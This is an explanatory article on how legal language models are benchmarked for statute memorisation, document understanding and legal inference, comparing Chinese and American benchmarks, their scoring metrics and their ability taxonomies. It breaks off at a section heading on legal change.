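# Testing legal language models on memorisation, understanding and logical inference, and whether legal specialisation helps

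## Legal language models and how they are tested

A legal language model is a language model that developers have trained further on statutes, court judgments and other legal material. They hope it will know more law and reason better with it than a general model, which is trained on all kinds of text. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many legal benchmarks sort their tasks into levels by ability, starting with recalling a rule, then interpreting a document, then drawing a legal conclusion from rules and facts.

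Researchers in this area ask what a score on memorisation, understanding or logical inference shows about a model, and whether legal training helps. Both questions are harder to answer than they look, partly because the same model can seem ignorant or competent depending on what the tester gives it.

### What a model stores and what it reads

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that store what the model has learnt. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for language researchers, explains that the parameters stay fixed once people start using the model, so it does not learn from the questions it receives. If a tester asks for the text of a statute and supplies nothing else, the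 model has to produce it from its parameters. Researchers call what the parameters store "parametric knowledge", or more plainly, "memory".

The model's other source of knowledge is the prompt, the text it receives along with the question. *Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026) distinguishes knowledge in the parameters, knowledge in the prompt, and knowledge from retrieval, in which a search system finds passages in an outside collection and inserts them. A "closed-book" test provides no such material, while an "open-book" test provides the relevant law.

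Two tasks from LawBench, a benchmark for Chinese law by Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023), show the difference between testing recall and testing understanding. In the recall task, the model must recite Article 257 of the Criminal Law, which punishes the use of violence to interfere with another person's freedom to marry. The prompt contains the article's number but not its content. In the understanding task, the prompt contains a long extract from a judgment about two unpaid loans, and the model must identify who borrowed the money. A model that had seen no Chinese statutes in training could in principle answer this question correctly.

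In practice, it is hard to tell which parts of an answer came from memory, because nothing in the answer marks them. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts whatever the supplied text entails as knowledge from the prompt, and everything else as parametric knowledge, or memory. By that measure, reasoning models, which write out several steps before they answer, drew least on the supplied text. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when memory and the prompt conflict, models rely on memory more often as the prompt gets longer. This is a problem in law, where a model may have memorised a version of a statute that the legislature has since amended.

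How much a model's score depends on access to legal sources varies from test to test. *NitiBench+* (2026) asks models questions about Thai law under three conditions: with no help, with a search tool, and with the sections the court relied on already in the prompt. One legal model, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, scored 2.91 from memory, the same level as its base model (the general model its developers started from), and gained 2.52 points when it could search. *GRACE* (2026) shows an even stronger dependence in a Canadian experiment with CLeAR-4B, a small model whose training examples always included the text of the relevant act. The share of its citations that lacked support in the source rose from 19.5% with the act in the prompt to 83.2% without it. The model had apparently learned to use a statute supplied in the prompt but had not learned the statute's contents.

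Supplying the relevant legal text does not always help a model much. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 92.7% of 300 exam questions correctly from memory and 94.3% when given the right statutory article. Each question had only three options, and the model seems to have answered by eliminating the wrong ones. A high score with the text supplied is therefore weak evidence that a model used the text.

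In *GPBam* (2026), models wrote full legal opinions on 81 public-law cases in the style of the German state examination. In a separate task, they reproduced the text of named provisions from memory. Models that recited well also tended to write good opinions, but giving models the statutory text did not close the gap between weak and strong ones. If strong models did better simply because they remembered the provisions, supplying the text should have narrowed the gap more than it did. A plausible explanation is that good recitation reflects something broader, such as how much German law was in a model's training data.

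### How developers make a legal model

Developers can change the parameters of a base model in three main ways. Continued pretraining resumes the original next-token prediction on a large body of legal text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions and the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

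Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, used all three to turn the general Qwen3 models into a family of Chinese legal models. For the fine-tuning stage, they gave a stronger model statutes and expert guidance and had it write worked answers. They then had a model rewrite those answers to remove any reference to sources, because real users seldom supply one. The new models thus learnt to answer from memory, even though their training answers were written with sources at hand.

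### How a benchmark works

A benchmark consists of tasks, and each task is a set of questions with reference answers. The tester runs every model on the same questions, and a program extracts each answer and compares it with the reference. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, which the model can imitate without any change to its parameters. Fei and colleagues tested models with no examples and with one, while *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024), a larger Chinese benchmark, used none and three.

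Three measures cover most of the scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of questions that the model gets exactly right.
- **F1** combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- **ROUGE-L** scores a written answer by the longest sequence of words that it shares with the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed.

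"Recall" in the F1 formula means the share of correct answers that a model finds, and is unrelated to memory. Suppose a judgment rests on two articles of the criminal code and a model lists those two and one more. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.8. Its accuracy would be 0, because the list is not exactly right.

### Why the legal system matters

Law differs from country to country. China has a civil-law system, in which, according to Fei and colleagues, judges must base their decisions on the articles of statutes, and applying codes matters more than studying earlier cases. Common-law systems such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom rely heavily on precedent, the decisions of earlier courts. The difference is one of degree, since American lawyers also spend plenty of time on statutes.

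What a model needs to remember depends on the legal system. A recall test for Chinese law can check whether a model knows the wording of a numbered article. A test for American law would also have to cover what courts decided and in which cases. The errors differ too. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how a lawyer filed a brief, written with ChatGPT, that cited more than half a dozen precedents that did not exist. The nearest equivalent in a code-based system is a real article number with invented wording.

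Test results from one legal system do not transfer easily to another. Corbo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing score on the American bar exam with zero-shot prompts, but a Chinese court can learn very little from that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the *LexEval* tasks mainly cover statute law and that models may perform differently where case law governs. Germany and South Korea also have civil-law systems, so their tests are closer in kind to the Chinese ones, but memorising the German codes does not teach a model Chinese law.

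### The exam and the court judgments

Chinese benchmarks are less independent of one another than they look, because many of their tasks come from the same two sources. The national legal qualification exam and a series of competitions called CAIL supply 11 of the 20 tasks in LawBench and 13 of the 23 in LexEval.

*JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 26,365 questions, each with four options, from practice websites and the 2009 to 2017 papers of China's national judicial exam. According to the paper, anyone who wants to become a lawyer or a judge in China must pass this exam, and only about 10% of candidates do so each year. The dataset separates knowledge questions, which are about legal concepts, from case questions, which describe a situation. One knowledge question asks whether a trademark, a star in the sky, gold teeth or fish in a pond count as "property" in civil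 law, and the correct answer is the fish. In one case question, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and offers him 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes, which he agrees to take. The candidate must work out that Alice has committed the crime of selling counterfeit money. Benchmark designers tend to use the knowledge questions to test memory and the case questions to test reasoning.

About half of the questions have more than one correct option, and a model earns the point only if it picks exactly the right set. Four options allow 15 possible sets, so a blind guess is right far less often than on a single-answer question, where it is right one time in four. LawBench kept only single-answer questions for its knowledge task, while *LexEval* drew its knowledge questions at random, so their scores can't be compared directly even though the questions come from the same source.

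Zhong and colleagues also tested people, who read the same passages that a search engine had found for the models. On knowledge questions, people with no legal experience scored 71% and legal professionals 77%. The gap was much wider on case questions, at 58% against 85%. In a sample of questions, the search had found all the necessary passages for about 60% of the knowledge questions but only 39% of the case questions, and the researchers attributed the gap between the two groups mainly to this missing material. The professionals could presumably supply it from memory, so even for humans a "reasoning" question can partly test recall.

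CAIL, the Chinese AI and Law challenge, supplies most of the rest. The 2018 contest attracted 601 teams (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of CAIL2018*). They had to predict from the facts of a criminal case which articles apply, what the charge is and how many months the defendant will serve. The data came from China Judgments Online, where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions in a standard format that a program can parse. The resulting dataset contains 2,676,075 cases (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018, *CAIL2018*). In one record, the outcome to predict for a defendant named Hu is Article 234 of the Criminal Law, intentional injury and 12 months. Later rounds added tasks such as reading comprehension, summarisation and the extraction of names and sums of money, and many of the understanding tasks in today's benchmarks come from CAIL.

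The cases are simpler than a real court's workload because Xiao and colleagues kept only those with a single defendant and dropped charges that appeared fewer than 30 times. Even so, the ten most common charges account for 79% of the cases, so the choice of measure matters. One of their early neural models predicted the charge with 97.6% accuracy but missed most of the rare charges, so its recall was only 21.4% when averaged equally across all 202 charges.

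Both collections have been public for years, so newer models may have met some of the questions, or the judgments behind them, during training.

### Better than what?

Claims that legal training works usually take the form "our model is better", but their meaning depends on which model it is compared with. In an invented example, a team trains a small general model on Chinese law, which raises its score from 40 to 55 correct answers on a 100-question exam. The strongest general model on the market, which is much larger and has no special legal training, answers 75 correctly. The legal model is therefore 15 points better than its base model but 20 points worse than the best general model.

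Both statements are true. The first is a same-base comparison, which keeps the starting model the same and so helps show whether the legal training worked. The second helps a law firm choose a model, but it reveals little about the training because the two models also differ in size, general training data and much else. Neither comparison shows how the same legal training would have changed the stronger model's score, which might have risen to 80 or fallen to 72.

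Beating every general model on a test is a stronger result for a legal model than beating its own base model, because the base is itself a general model. A legal model can improve on its base and still lose to other general models, as often happened in 2023. Fei and colleagues found that legal fine-tuning usually improved on the base model, but general models took the top six places in their zero-shot ranking.

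Even comparing a legal model with the general model it was built from can overstate the benefit of legal training. Developers often release a general model in two versions, a raw one and an official chat version with extra training in following instructions. Suppose that the raw model in the example scored 40 partly because it rambled instead of choosing a letter, and that the chat version scores 50. The team's fine-tuning taught its model both law and how to answer in the right form, so the gain is 15 points over the raw model but only 5 over the chat version.

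## How legal benchmarks divide ability into levels

A total exam score doesn't show which of a legal model's abilities improved, so many benchmark designers report a separate score for each level of ability. Some took their levels from educational psychology and others from the steps lawyers follow in working through a case. The schemes use similar labels but differ more than those labels suggest.

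### Bloom's taxonomy and LawBench

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his collaborators proposed a taxonomy of learning objectives in 1956, and teachers have since used it to plan courses and assess students. As Fei and colleagues present it, the taxonomy has six levels, from lowest to highest: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A law student who recites the article on theft only has to remember it. Explaining what the article means requires the student to understand it, deciding whether a particular defendant broke it requires the student to apply it, and drafting a better article would count as creating.

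LawBench, by Fei and colleagues, uses only the first three levels. Two of its 20 tasks test memorisation, ten test understanding and eight test what the paper calls "applying", which covers logical inference.

Fei and colleagues test memorisation with two tasks. In the first, a model recites numbered articles from 152 pieces of legislation under five core laws, plus recent amendments. In the second, it answers knowledge questions from the judicial exam. They argue that memory matters even when a model can look up the law, because no search tool reliably finds the right provision, and a model without the basic concepts could not connect the passages a search turns up.

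Each understanding task gives the model a text. In some tasks the model only has to locate something, such as the suspect or the stolen goods in a sentence from a theft case. In others it classifies the text, for instance by assigning an inquiry from a member of the public to one of 20 topics. The model also summarises news reports about legal matters, answers questions about judgments and corrects the language of legal documents. In argument mining, it reads a plaintiff's claim and picks which of five statements by the defence disputes it.

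Half of the applying tasks follow the order in which a judge decides a criminal case, from the relevant articles to the charge to the sentence. At each step the model receives the correct answers to the earlier ones, so a mistake about the articles doesn't affect its prediction of the charge. The sentencing task appears twice, once with only the article's number and once with its full text. Comparing the two results can show whether a model is able to use the text of a provision it is given. In the remaining tasks, the model answers exam questions about cases, responds to requests for legal advice, works out the sums of money involved in crimes, and names the article that governs a scenario.

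Fei and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks draw on several abilities, and they placed each of these under the ability they considered primary. The conference version of *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2024) has the same 20 tasks and three levels as the preprint but reports results for 21 models instead of 51.

### LexEval's six levels

Li and colleagues, who built LexEval, objected that benchmarks assembled from older datasets reflect what computer scientists find convenient to test, and that they leave out legal ethics. They too drew on Bloom's taxonomy, but they replaced its upper half with categories of their own. Their six levels are memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination, generation and ethics, and they cover 23 tasks and 14,150 questions. The first three levels contain 8,100 of those questions:

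| Level | Task | Source | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Legal concepts | JEC-QA | 500 |
| Memorisation | Legal rules | New, by experts | 1,000 |
| Memorisation | Legal evolution | New, by experts | 300 |
| Understanding | Legal element recognition | CAIL 2019 | 500 |
| Understanding | Legal fact verification | New, by experts | 300 |
| Understanding | Reading comprehension | CAIL 2021 | 100 |
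| Understanding | Relation extraction | CAIL 2022 | 500 |
| Understanding | Named-entity recognition | CAIL 2021 | 500 |
| Logic inference | Cause (charge) prediction | CAIL 2018 | 1,000 |
| Logic inference | Article prediction | CAIL 2018 | 1,000 |
| Logic inference | Penalty prediction | CAIL 2018 | 1,000 |
| Logic inference | Multi-hop reasoning | Qualification exam | 500 |
| Logic inference | Legal calculation | New, by experts | 400 |
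| Logic inference | Argument mining | CAIL 2021 | 500 |

"Discrimination" here means telling things apart by set criteria, and its two tasks are identifying similar cases and proofreading documents. At the generation level, the model writes summaries, judicial analyses, translations and open-ended exam answers. The ethics level covers bias, morality and privacy. Every task outside the generation level is multiple choice, because Li and colleagues wanted to score them all by accuracy alone.

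Ten of the 23 tasks are new. Li and colleagues hired 18 legal experts, nine men and nine women, all of whom had passed the national qualification exam. Each first wrote 100 trial questions and could continue only if reviewers approved at least 90% of them. The senior reviewers, who held doctorates in law, inspected the questions, and the team removed any that seemed too easy. At 70 cents for each approved question, the 6,250 questions cost $4,375. (The ten tasks as published add up to 6,050.)

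LexEval relies most heavily on old public data for its inference questions. Experts wrote only 400 of these 4,400 questions, compared with 1,300 of the 1,800 memorisation questions, and half of the inference tasks reuse criminal judgments from CAIL 2018.

### Levels based on the legal syllogism

*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), another Chinese benchmark, organises its tasks by legal method. It starts from the legal syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The major premise is the rule, for example that the law punishes theft. The minor premise is the facts, say that the defendant stole a set of batteries. The conclusion is that the defendant is guilty of theft.

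The benchmark divides 14 tasks into three stages. The five tasks in "basic information retrieval" involve obtaining the two premises of a legal syllogism, and include recommending an article, recognising the elements of a labour dispute and telling criminal cases from civil ones. In the six "legal foundation inference" tasks, the model reaches a preliminary result: a charge, a range of prison terms, the outcome of a civil claim, the point in dispute, the more similar of two cases, or the answer to an exam question. The three tasks in "complex legal application" are supposed to require the whole syllogism, and consist of writing a court's reasoning, answering questions about a judgment and advising a client.

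Some of the tasks fit their levels badly. For the article task, Dai and colleagues gave the model only three articles to choose from, on traffic accidents, theft and intentional injury, and described each in the prompt. A model can match a burglary to the article on theft without knowing the criminal code. The questions about judgments are placed at the most advanced level, but they test ordinary reading comprehension, because the prompt tells the model to answer with a clause or fragment from the supplied text.

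### Issue, rule, application and conclusion

American law schools teach a four-step method called IRAC: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw the conclusion. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) uses these steps to organise 162 tasks from 36 datasets. Legal professionals designed many of the tasks to test skills they considered useful or interesting.

Guha and colleagues illustrate the method with BusinessMart, an invented manufacturing company. Amy sues it in federal court under diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida. Its headquarters, where the chief executive and the board work, are in California. The court must decide where the company has its "principal place of business".

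- Issue: where is BusinessMart's principal place of business?
- Rule: in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place where a corporation's senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities.
- Application: the chief executive and the board members are senior officers, and they run the company from California.
- Conclusion: the principal place of business is California.

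The example also shows why reasoning is hard to test on its own. A model that did not recall *Hertz* might reason sensibly from the sales figures and answer Texas. A tester who looked only at the final answer would record this failure of memory as a failure of reasoning. Guha and colleagues remove this ambiguity by supplying the rule in the prompt in the tasks that test conclusions.

Their benchmark has six types of reasoning, because they split the work of a lawyer into the four IRAC steps and two further skills that they thought the method did not capture:

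| Type | Example of what the model must do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether a post on a legal forum raises a question about public benefits | 17 |
| Rule-recall | Name the four requirements for certifying a class action in a federal court | 5 |
| Rule-application | Explain why a contract to sell a bicycle falls under the law on the sale of goods | 12, shared with rule-conclusion |
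| Rule-conclusion | State which body of law governs that contract | 12, shared with rule-application |
| Interpretation | Decide whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other | 118 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Decide whether a sentence from a court opinion defines a term | 10 |

Guha and colleagues test application and conclusion on the same tasks but score them differently. For a conclusion, they check only the outcome. For an application, they ask the model to explain its answer, then grade whether the explanation is free of errors and whether it contains any analysis. Suppose Alice agrees to sell Bob her bicycle. The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules on commercial transactions, governs sales of goods, while judge-made common law governs contracts for services and real estate. An answer that only states this rule and concludes that the code applies is correct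 but contains no analysis. To earn credit for analysis, the model has to say that a bicycle is a good, a step that is trivial here but is most of the lawyer's job in harder cases.

Nearly three-quarters of the tasks test interpretation, and many of these concern American contracts and merger agreements. Only five test recall, so a model's average over the whole collection is a poor measure of how much law it remembers. Guha and colleagues also included only questions with an objectively correct answer, so the tasks don't test how a model handles disputes on which competent lawyers would disagree.

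### LexGenius and its twenty abilities

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, December 2025), a Chinese benchmark, uses a more elaborate scheme. It divides legal ability into seven dimensions: understanding, reasoning, application, ethics, language, law and society, and judicial practice. These branch into eleven tasks and then twenty abilities, tested with 8,385 multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues derive the dimensions partly from Bloom's taxonomy and partly from models of professional competence for lawyers, and draw on further educational and interpretive theories for the lower layers.

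The benchmark's developers started from recent exam questions and court cases to limit contamination. They used language models to turn exam questions with several correct options into questions with one, and to write new questions on subjects such as the boundary between law and morality. Nine master's candidates in law reviewed the results. Two of them scored each question independently, and a third was brought in when the scores were far apart. A question needed an average of at least four points out of five to be kept.

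Liu and colleagues wanted to find out where a model fails, for example whether it misread a provision, applied the wrong one or overlooked an ethical problem. Their twenty narrow abilities would serve that purpose better if some of them did not overlap. One ability, under ethics, is judging the boundary between law and morality and resolving ethical conflicts. Another, under law and society, is understanding and managing conflicts between law and morality. A lawyer would struggle to say which of the two a given question tests. The ability to interpret texts critically and work out the legislature's intent is also filed under ethics, although it looks much more like legal understanding, which has its own dimension.

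The middle layer of tasks adds little, because four of the eleven tasks cover exactly the same questions as a whole dimension and five consist of a single ability. Only the two tasks under judicial practice group several abilities within a larger dimension. Bloom's highest level, creation, has no clear place in the benchmark, as might be expected in a multiple-choice test.

### The same task at different levels

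If the levels described real differences between abilities, designers working independently should usually put the same kind of task at the same level. Sometimes they do. Finding names and objects in a text counts as understanding in both LawBench and LexEval, and as basic retrieval in LAiW. Many other tasks move around:

| Kind of task | LawBench | LexEval | LAiW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | Understanding | Understanding | Basic information retrieval |
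| Charge prediction | Applying | Logic inference | Legal foundation inference |
| Proofreading | Understanding | Discrimination | None |
| Argument mining | Understanding | Logic inference | None |
| Finding the point in dispute | Understanding | None | Legal foundation inference |
| Summarisation | Understanding | Generation | Basic information retrieval |
| Reading comprehension | Understanding | Understanding | Complex legal application |
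| Finding the relevant article | Applying | Logic inference | Basic information retrieval |

The benchmarks disagree partly because they classify tasks by different properties. To summarise a judgment, a model must understand it and then write something. Fei and colleagues classified their summarisation task under understanding, while Li and colleagues classified theirs under generation. "Generation" describes the form of the answer more than the thinking behind it, so a generation task can also require abilities from the other levels. Writing a judicial analysis, for example, requires legal inference as well as good prose.

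Argument mining is a more troubling case. Both teams made it a multiple-choice task, so the form of the answer can't explain why they placed it at different levels. Whether a defendant's statement disputes a plaintiff's claim depends on what the two sentences mean, which suggests understanding, but it may also depend on which facts matter under the law, which suggests inference. Both placements are defensible. I expect the right one to vary from question to question, and a single label for the whole task hides that variation.

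Tasks with the same name can require different abilities. To find the relevant article in LawBench, a model reads the facts and has to produce the article numbers itself, so it needs to remember the criminal code. In LAiW, it chooses among three articles whose descriptions are included in the prompt. Given this difference, it is reasonable that LawBench places the task at its applying level and LAiW places it at its most basic level. An "understanding score" or an "inference score" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks it covers and what the prompts supplied.

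The models' results can also help check whether two levels measure separate abilities. If they do, some models should be strong on one and weak on the other. Liu and colleagues report low correlations between most of their abilities, tasks and dimensions, and take this as evidence that the categories are independent. Their scores for the twelve models appear to conflict with this. With the plain prompt, the correlation between legal understanding and legal reasoning across those models is 0.99, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. Even application and ethics, which sound very different, correlate at 0.92. The twelve models range from very small to very large, and larger models tend to be better at everything, so these correlations don't prove that understanding and reasoning are the same ability. But the separate scores add little when the models differ so much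 in general strength.

### Do the levels form a ladder?

Bloom's levels run from low to high. In applying them to law, Fei and colleagues write that "intuitively" a model must acquire the lower skills before it can excel at the higher ones, but they do not test this assumption. Li and colleagues also describe a hierarchy of abilities, but they say it does not imply a linear learning process, since a model can move back and forth between tasks at different levels during training.

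These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "ladder" can mean that models learn the levels in order, that higher levels are harder, or that success at a higher level depends on the skills below it. Li and colleagues reject only the claim about learning. A lawyer might well learn an article's meaning by applying it to cases, but still need to know that meaning to apply it reliably.

The best-known evidence that the levels don't form a ladder of increasing difficulty comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested 18 models in 2023. Six of the seven legal models did best at the most advanced level. Lawyer-LLaMA, for example, scored 30.9 on basic retrieval, 6.4 on foundation inference and 50.5 on complex application. They concluded that such models had learnt to produce legal prose without the reasoning behind it. GPT-4's scores, by contrast, fell from 80.9 to 69.3 and then to 58.7, as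 expected if each level is harder than the last.

Much of the reversal comes from how the stages are scored and which tasks they include. Scores at the advanced stage are based largely on word overlap with a reference text, while most tasks at the other two stages use F1, so scores from different stages are not directly comparable. The advanced stage also includes the reading-comprehension task, on which Lawyer-LLaMA scored 85.7. Without that task, the gap between Lawyer-LLaMA's advanced and basic scores shrinks from about 20 points to 2. For two other legal models, HanFei and Fuzi-Mingcha, it shrinks from about 15 points to 2.

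Among the very low scores in the middle, Lawyer-LLaMA got 0.24 out of 100 on charge prediction, where it had three charges to choose from. Blind guessing would score far higher, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the required form, rather than merely reasoning badly about the law. Failing to follow an instruction is a real defect, but it doesn't show whether the model could identify a theft.

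The reversal partly held in a test that did not rely on word overlap. Dai and colleagues asked legal experts to compare the models' court reasoning with reference texts in 50 criminal cases. The experts preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's version 65% of the time and HanFei's 59%, against 38% for GPT-4. Both legal models had done far worse than GPT-4 on the basic tasks. They seem to have learnt how a Chinese judgment should read, a useful skill that a model can apparently acquire without mastering the supposedly simpler ones.

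The LexGenius results also fit poorly with the idea that each level is harder than the last. Liu and colleagues match Bloom's "evaluate" level to ethics and to law and society, which should make those dimensions harder than application. Yet with the plain prompt, all twelve models scored at least 15 points higher on ethics than on application. The six legal professionals who took the test scored slightly lower on ethics (85%) than on application (89%). Ethical questions may be easier for models than for people, or these particular questions may be easier because language models wrote many of them.

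Average scores can't show whether higher skills depend on lower ones, so the question remains open. To find out, a tester would have to give the model every step of the same case and check whether it reaches the right conclusion less often when it gets the rule or the facts wrong. LawBench's sentencing tasks cannot show this, because the model receives the correct article and charge in advance. Guha and colleagues test each step of IRAC separately and leave tasks that combine the steps for future work.

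## Memorisation of legal knowledge

In legal benchmarks, "memorisation" covers three abilities that don't always go together, all tested without giving the model any legal text to consult. Recitation means writing out a named article word for word. Recognition means picking the correct rule, or the correct content of a numbered article, from several options. The third ability is knowing what the law provided at a particular time, or how an amendment changed it. A law student might be able to recite China's current article on the age of criminal responsibility without knowing that an amendment had lowered that age to 12.

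Machine-learning researchers usually use "memorisation" in a narrower sense, to mean that a model reproduces text from its training data, and they often treat it as a risk. In *CLaw*, a benchmark of Chinese statutory knowledge, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that memorisation helps models recall facts but can leak sensitive information, and that it depends on the model's size and how often a text recurs in the training data. Reciting a statute is memorisation in both senses, but recognising a rule need not be memorisation in the narrower sense, since a model could have learnt the rule from textbooks and commentaries without storing any particular wording. A model that has memorised an exam question and its answer can score the point without knowing the rule.

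### How ROUGE-L scores a recited article

LawBench scores recitation with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. If the article has *m* words, the answer has *n* words and the longest sequence they share has *L* words, then recall is *L*/*m* and precision is *L*/*n*. Their F1, the most common version of the score, simplifies to 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

Take an invented law with a single article of 11 words: "The buyer may return the goods within thirty days of delivery." Three models try to recite it:

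| Answer | Legally correct? | *n* | *L* | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer may not return the goods within thirty days of delivery. | No | 12 | 11 | 22/23 = 0.96 |
| The buyer may return the goods within ten days of delivery. | No | 11 | 10 | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| After receiving an item, a purchaser has thirty days to send it back. | Yes | 13 | 2 | 4/24 = 0.17 |

The first answer gets almost full marks even though it denies the buyer's right. The third answer would meet the buyer's needs but gets almost no marks, because the only words it shares with the article are "thirty days".

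The low score for the paraphrase is partly deliberate, since a lawyer who quotes a statute needs its exact words. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes a recitation test built from 3,165 provisions of labour law. One question is what Article 16 of the law on mediating and arbitrating labour disputes contains, and the test's instructions forbid paraphrase and explanation. The high scores for the two wrong answers are harder to defend, because a single word in a statute can decide a case.

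Other measures of similarity have the same weakness. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and inserting "not" takes only four, counting the space. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-L cannot fully reflect how people would judge an answer. A recitation score is best read as a measure of how much of the wording a model reproduced, and someone has to read the answers to find out whether the errors matter.

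### Reciting and citing statutes

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 15.38 out of 100 on LawBench's recitation task. The best general model, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored only 18.54. Two legal models did better, presumably because of their legal training. Fuzi-Mingcha scored 25.22 and Wisdom-Interrogatory scored 43.05.

GPT-4's score suggests that it probably knew very little of the wording. Eight general models, including GPT-4, scored between 14.9 and 15.9 on recitation, although their accuracy on LawBench's knowledge questions ranged from 3.8% to 55.2%. Any fluent passage of Chinese legal prose will share some common words with the right article, so a model may be able to score about 15 without knowing the article.

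The models that were best at reciting the law were not the best at recognising rules in multiple-choice questions. One of these knowledge questions is about which country's law determines whether a marriage is valid when a Chinese court hears a divorce case with a foreign element. (It is the law of the place where the couple married.) GPT-4 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, against 15.4% for Wisdom-Interrogatory and 7.8% for Fuzi-Mingcha. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the two legal models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Fei and colleagues marked a reply wrong if their program found more than one option in it. These scores are therefore a poor measure of which rules the two models knew.

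Xu and colleagues tested recall in much more detail. They collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 dated versions and divided the articles into paragraphs and subparagraphs, because judges often have to cite the law that precisely. This produced 64,849 entries. In one task, the model receives a citation and a date and writes out the text of the provision. In the other, it receives the text and the version of the law and gives the provision's number.

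Xu and colleagues gave both tasks to ten general models and no legal ones. On the numbering task, Doubao-1.5-Pro named the right article 58.8% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%. Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%, and the other six models, all from American companies, scored lower. OpenAI's o1 often replied that it could not give the answer. When the models also had to name the correct paragraph, their average accuracy fell to about a third of its previous level. The researchers conclude that size alone does not make a model memorise statutes, and suggest that how often the training data repeats them may matter.

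Their examples of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes show why a similarity score isn't enough:

- Asked for Article 63 of the road traffic safety law, it wrote out the whole of Article 62 first and then the correct text.
- In a provision of the patent law on confidentiality reviews, it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures".
- Asked for an article that lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China, it invented a provision about people stranded by natural disasters, equipment failure or traffic accidents.
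- It declined to quote a law from April 2024 on the grounds that its knowledge ended in July 2024.

The invented provision is the most worrying of these because it reads like a real one, so a user who didn't know the article would have no reason to doubt it. The refusal makes no sense, but it at least sends the user to an official source.

### Recognising the right rule

General models have improved enormously at recognising rules. In 2024, Li and colleagues published GPT-4's results on LexEval's questions about concepts, rules and legal change ("legal evolution"). In February 2026, the LegalOne paper by Li and colleagues reported results for newer models on the same three tasks:

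| Model | Concepts (%) | Rules (%) | Legal change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 results) | 34.0 | 35.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 68.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.6 | 72.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 87.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57.4 | 99.3 | 18.7 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 66.4 | 98.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.6 | 96.0 | 31.3 |

The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the 2024 test always took the model's most probable next word, while the 2026 test allowed some randomness. That difference could hardly explain a rise from 35.4% to 96.0% on rules. Contamination might explain some of the rise, because the questions have been public since 2024.

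The rules task is also much easier than recitation. One sample question asks for the content of Article 645 of the Civil Code and offers four provisions, on auctions, child maintenance after divorce, the transfer of contractual rights, and lost property. A model that knows roughly which part of the code deals with contracts can rule out divorce and lost property, leaving two options. Qwen3-Max's score of 99.3% shows that it connects article numbers with their subjects very reliably, but not that it could write the articles out. The task also covers only the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, probably the two most quoted Chinese laws, whereas the CLaw test includes obscure statutes that a model may rarely have encountered.

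Models have improved more slowly on legal concepts. Many of these judicial-exam questions are harder because they have more than one correct option. One asks about the theory behind different structures of criminal procedure, which a model could not answer by matching a number to a subject. Kimi-K2-thinking had the best score in the 2026 results, 66.4%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, though models released since then may score higher.

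Worked examples in the prompt do little to improve recall. With three examples, GPT-4's score on rules rose from 35.4% to 42.3%, but its score on concepts fell from 34.0% to 31.0%. On LawBench's recitation task, one example raised its score by less than two points. This is unsurprising, because an example can show a model how to lay out an answer but doesn't supply the content of a different article. Li and colleagues also doubt that examples in the prompt are a good way to give a model legal knowledge.

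Recall of American law needs a different kind of test. In LEGALBENCH's five rule-recall tasks, a model may have to name the four requirements for certifying a class action. It can word them correctly in many ways, and an examiner would check whether all four are there. Rules made by courts also have no official one-paragraph text to recite. A high score on such a question is therefore evidence of a different ability from a high ROUGE-L score on an article of Chinese law, though both are called recall.

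### Why knowledge of legal change lags behind

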